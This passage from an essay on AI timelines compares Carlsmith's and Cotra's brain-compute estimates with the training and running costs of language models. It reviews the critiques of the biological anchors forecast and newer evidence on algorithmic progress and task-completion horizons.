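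A100: 1e15 / 250 = 4e12 operations

Brain: 1e14 / 20 = 5e12 synaptic events

By this count, the brain and the chip are about equally efficient. But the calculation treats a synaptic event as equal to one low-precision operation, which is a disputed assumption. The chip also reaches its peak rate only on work that suits it.

One critic replied that even if Cannell is right about energy, this is irrelevant to Yudkowsky's conclusion, which concerns the number of operations. The brain could spend as little energy as possible on every synaptic event and still use far more events than a better algorithm would. Cannell answered that he was addressing the specific claim about energy, which Yudkowsky had offered as evidence of general inefficiency. Yudkowsky's argument about sequential steps doesn't depend on that claim.

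Cannell also argues that researchers are not exploring independently of evolution, because deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain. If they copied the brain's full design, the copy would need a similar amount of computing power. Others replied that researchers have insight, which evolution lacks, and may borrow one useful idea from the brain while ignoring the rest. Current AI systems seem closer to this partial borrowing than to a full copy.

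### What a newborn brain already has

The lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP also leaves out whatever evolution built into a newborn's brain. If engineers lack equivalents, they have to search for them, and the figure doesn't include the computation for that search.

Karnofsky replies that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Engineers can reason about why a design failed, while evolution can only keep what happens to survive. The search would therefore take between zero and 1e41 FLOP, the evolution anchor's figure, and that range is too wide to use for correcting the lifetime figure.

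Published figures for AI training leave out a similar search, the experiments a company runs to learn how to train its models. In a comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, his 2025 update of Davidson's model, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total spending on computing in 2024 was about $7 billion. Some of that paid for serving customers, but some paid for these experiments. Comparing one training run with one childhood is therefore fairer than it first appears, since both leave out most of the work that made the learning possible.

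### How much computation existing systems use

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, or 20 times the lifetime figure. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain would take more than 600 years to do that much computation. The largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate by September 2025 took about 5e26 FLOP, or about 16,000 years of computation by a brain at that rate.

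A higher brain estimate doesn't easily remove this excess. The top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 1e17 FLOP/s, is 100 times the central estimate and gives a lifetime figure of 1e26 FLOP. The largest training run still used five times that much, so even on this estimate, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough for human-level AI with the training methods of the time.

Comparing the computing power needed to run the systems gives the opposite result. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Three or four words a second is about five tokens a second. The table also shows 100 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person can read. These illustrative calculations leave out the extra arithmetic for long documents.

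| Model | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 5 tokens per second | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters | 3.5e11 | 1.8e12 | 3.5e13 |
| Hypothetical model using 1 trillion parameters per token | 2e12 | 1e13 | 2e14 |

Neither the developers nor Epoch AI appears to have published such figures for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the second row is an assumption. To use 1e15 FLOP/s at five tokens a second, a model would have to use 1e14 parameters for each token, which is about the lowest estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

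A single copy of a language model probably runs on much less computing power than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but its training used far more computation than a brain would perform in a lifetime at that rate. The model is a smaller network than a child's brain and learns from far more data.

The brain-based estimate is that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level system. A common objection is that this must be too low, because GPT-4's training used more than 1e24 FLOP without producing human-level AI. But the estimate is for running a system, not training it, so a model that runs on 1e13 FLOP/s doesn't test it, however long the model was trained.

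### Which inputs to the anchors forecast were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Yudkowsky once gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2052. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* concludes that Yudkowsky won the argument. Alexander agrees that the 2050s no longer seem plausible, but he thinks most of the model was right and one bad input made the forecast wrong. Both judgments are based on comparing Cotra's date with what people expect now. The date remains untested because transformative AI, as she defines it, has not arrived, but several of the inputs can already be checked.

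Crox's update is the most detailed check. The interactive version of Davidson's model had given 2040 for AI that can automate the whole economy.

| Input | Original model | Crox's update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 2.5 times | About 12 times |
| Effective compute needed for full automation | 1e36 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP |
| Date with only the new growth rate | 2040 | Late 2034 |
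| Date with only the new requirement | 2040 | 2032 |
| Date with both changes | 2040 | Late 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten gives slightly different growth rates: an expected 3.6 times a year and a measured 10.7 times a year. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and making more cautious assumptions, Crox arrived at a mean of 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

Faster algorithms account for only part of the shift. The new growth rate moved the date by about six years on its own, while the lower requirement moved it by eight. Crox based the lower requirement on existing AI systems, not on the brain. He assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development, then used Davidson's estimate of the distance from there to 100%. He says the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence.

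Cotra's largest error among the trends was still in algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three years. Over five years, training becomes about 3 to 6 times as efficient at Cotra's rate and roughly 180 to 1,000 times as efficient at the newer rates.

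Even these rates may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year when it includes the later stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The next table converts the 5e26 FLOP run into the computation that the same job would have needed with 2020 methods, and compares it with Cotra's medians. The conversion is illustrative and assumes that each rate held for five years. For the short horizon, the table uses the 1e31 FLOP that Cotra assumed for 2020 in her forecast of algorithmic progress, not the 1e32 in the earlier table of anchors.

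| Yearly improvement in software | Improvement over five years | 5e26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Anchors passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 4 times | 2e27 | None |
| 2 times | 32 times | 1.6e28 | Lifetime |
| 3 times | 240 times | 1.2e29 | Lifetime |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 5e31 | Lifetime, short horizon |
| 50 times | 300 million times | 1.6e35 | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

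The largest training run of 2025 exceeded either none or four of Cotra's six anchors, depending on a rate that nobody has measured well. The absence of transformative AI in 2025 therefore doesn't show whether the anchors were too high, too low or about right.

Epoch AI also doubts that "algorithmic progress" is the right name for what these estimates measure. Much of the gain may come from better training data, and some of it depends on scale. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network, the LSTM, at 1e15 FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extrapolated to 1e23 FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, though this goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If the extrapolation holds, spending more on computation also makes the software gain larger, so the two are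 not separate inputs, although Cotra's model assumed they were.

Some readers noticed early that the algorithm forecast was the weak point of Cotra's model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that she had little evidence for it, though his main complaint, that the model depends on Moore's law continuing, turned out to matter less. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did. He also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for important trends, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

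Cotra judged artificial systems to be about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In 2026, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out another fault in a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He argued that most of these comparisons are weak evidence about machine learning in 2020, because they would have given much the same penalty 20 years earlier or later, even though software changed enormously over that time. This illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint that a biological comparison leaves out how much people know.

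Alexander finds that the choice of anchors hardly affects the forecast. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* replies that such averaging hides errors. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two usually combine into an error of less than a factor of five, but only if every guess is connected to reality. The essay argues that the evolution anchor, where nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation, does not meet this condition.

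In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy's late forecasts for human-level AI controlled funding and crowded out saner views. Defenders reply that the report was full of caveats, that many people in effective altruism then expected even later dates, and that Cotra moved her median to 2040 within two years.

### What the systems can do

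Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI systems would soon complete tasks that take a person a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that take a person that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

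Alexander concludes from results like these that Cotra's short-horizon anchor is ruled out, since AI could do tasks that take seconds long ago and this didn't transform the world. But METR's horizon is the length of a task, while Cotra's is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model can learn mostly by predicting the next word, which has a horizon of about a second in Cotra's sense, and still complete tasks that last for hours. If anything, this supports Cotra's later view that short horizons might be enough, though developers now also train models on whole tasks.

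Crox expected AI to be able to automate at least 20% of AI research and development by the end of 2026. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This figure measures something different from Crox's forecast because it covers work under human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that an AI system can carry out a long technical project and still lack the judgement needed for good research.

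### Three explanations for the remaining gap

One explanation is that Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is too low. Dendrites, learning or something else may take far more arithmetic than it allows, and a human-level system may need 1e17 FLOP/s or more. If so, the remaining weaknesses of AI models should shrink mainly as the models use more computing power to run, and better training at today's model sizes should bring smaller and smaller gains. This explanation is untested because current models probably run on less than 1e15 FLOP/s.

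The estimate could also be about right, with software as the constraint. In that case, models should keep improving without more computation, and there is some evidence that they have. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that took about the same training compute and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch also notes that AI improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. This evidence shows that software was a constraint, but not that it is the only one left, because models could improve in this way and still stop short of human level.

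A third view is that no single amount of computation marks human level. AI already does some tasks better than people while using far less computing power than the brain, and fails at others that people find easy. If ability stays this uneven, AI will pass human performance at different times in different tasks, and a date for "human-level AI" will depend mostly on which tasks the forecaster counts. Carlsmith's standard includes all of them, so the computing power needed to meet it depends on the hardest task, even if most of the economic effects arrive much earlier.

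These explanations can be true together. A brain-sized model might need better software for most tasks and more computing power for a few.

Carlsmith claims only that there is probably a program that can do everything a brain can do at 1e15 FLOP/s, which is hard to refute. Someone could prove that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough by building such a system, but if a system fails, a defender can always say that it had the wrong software. Repeated failures should still lower our confidence in the claim, though we don't know how many of the possible programs people have tried.

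A forecast can avoid this problem by naming the software and the date. For example, someone could predict that the training methods of 2026 will produce a human-level system that runs on 1e15 FLOP/s by 2035. That prediction could fail even if Carlsmith's estimate is right.
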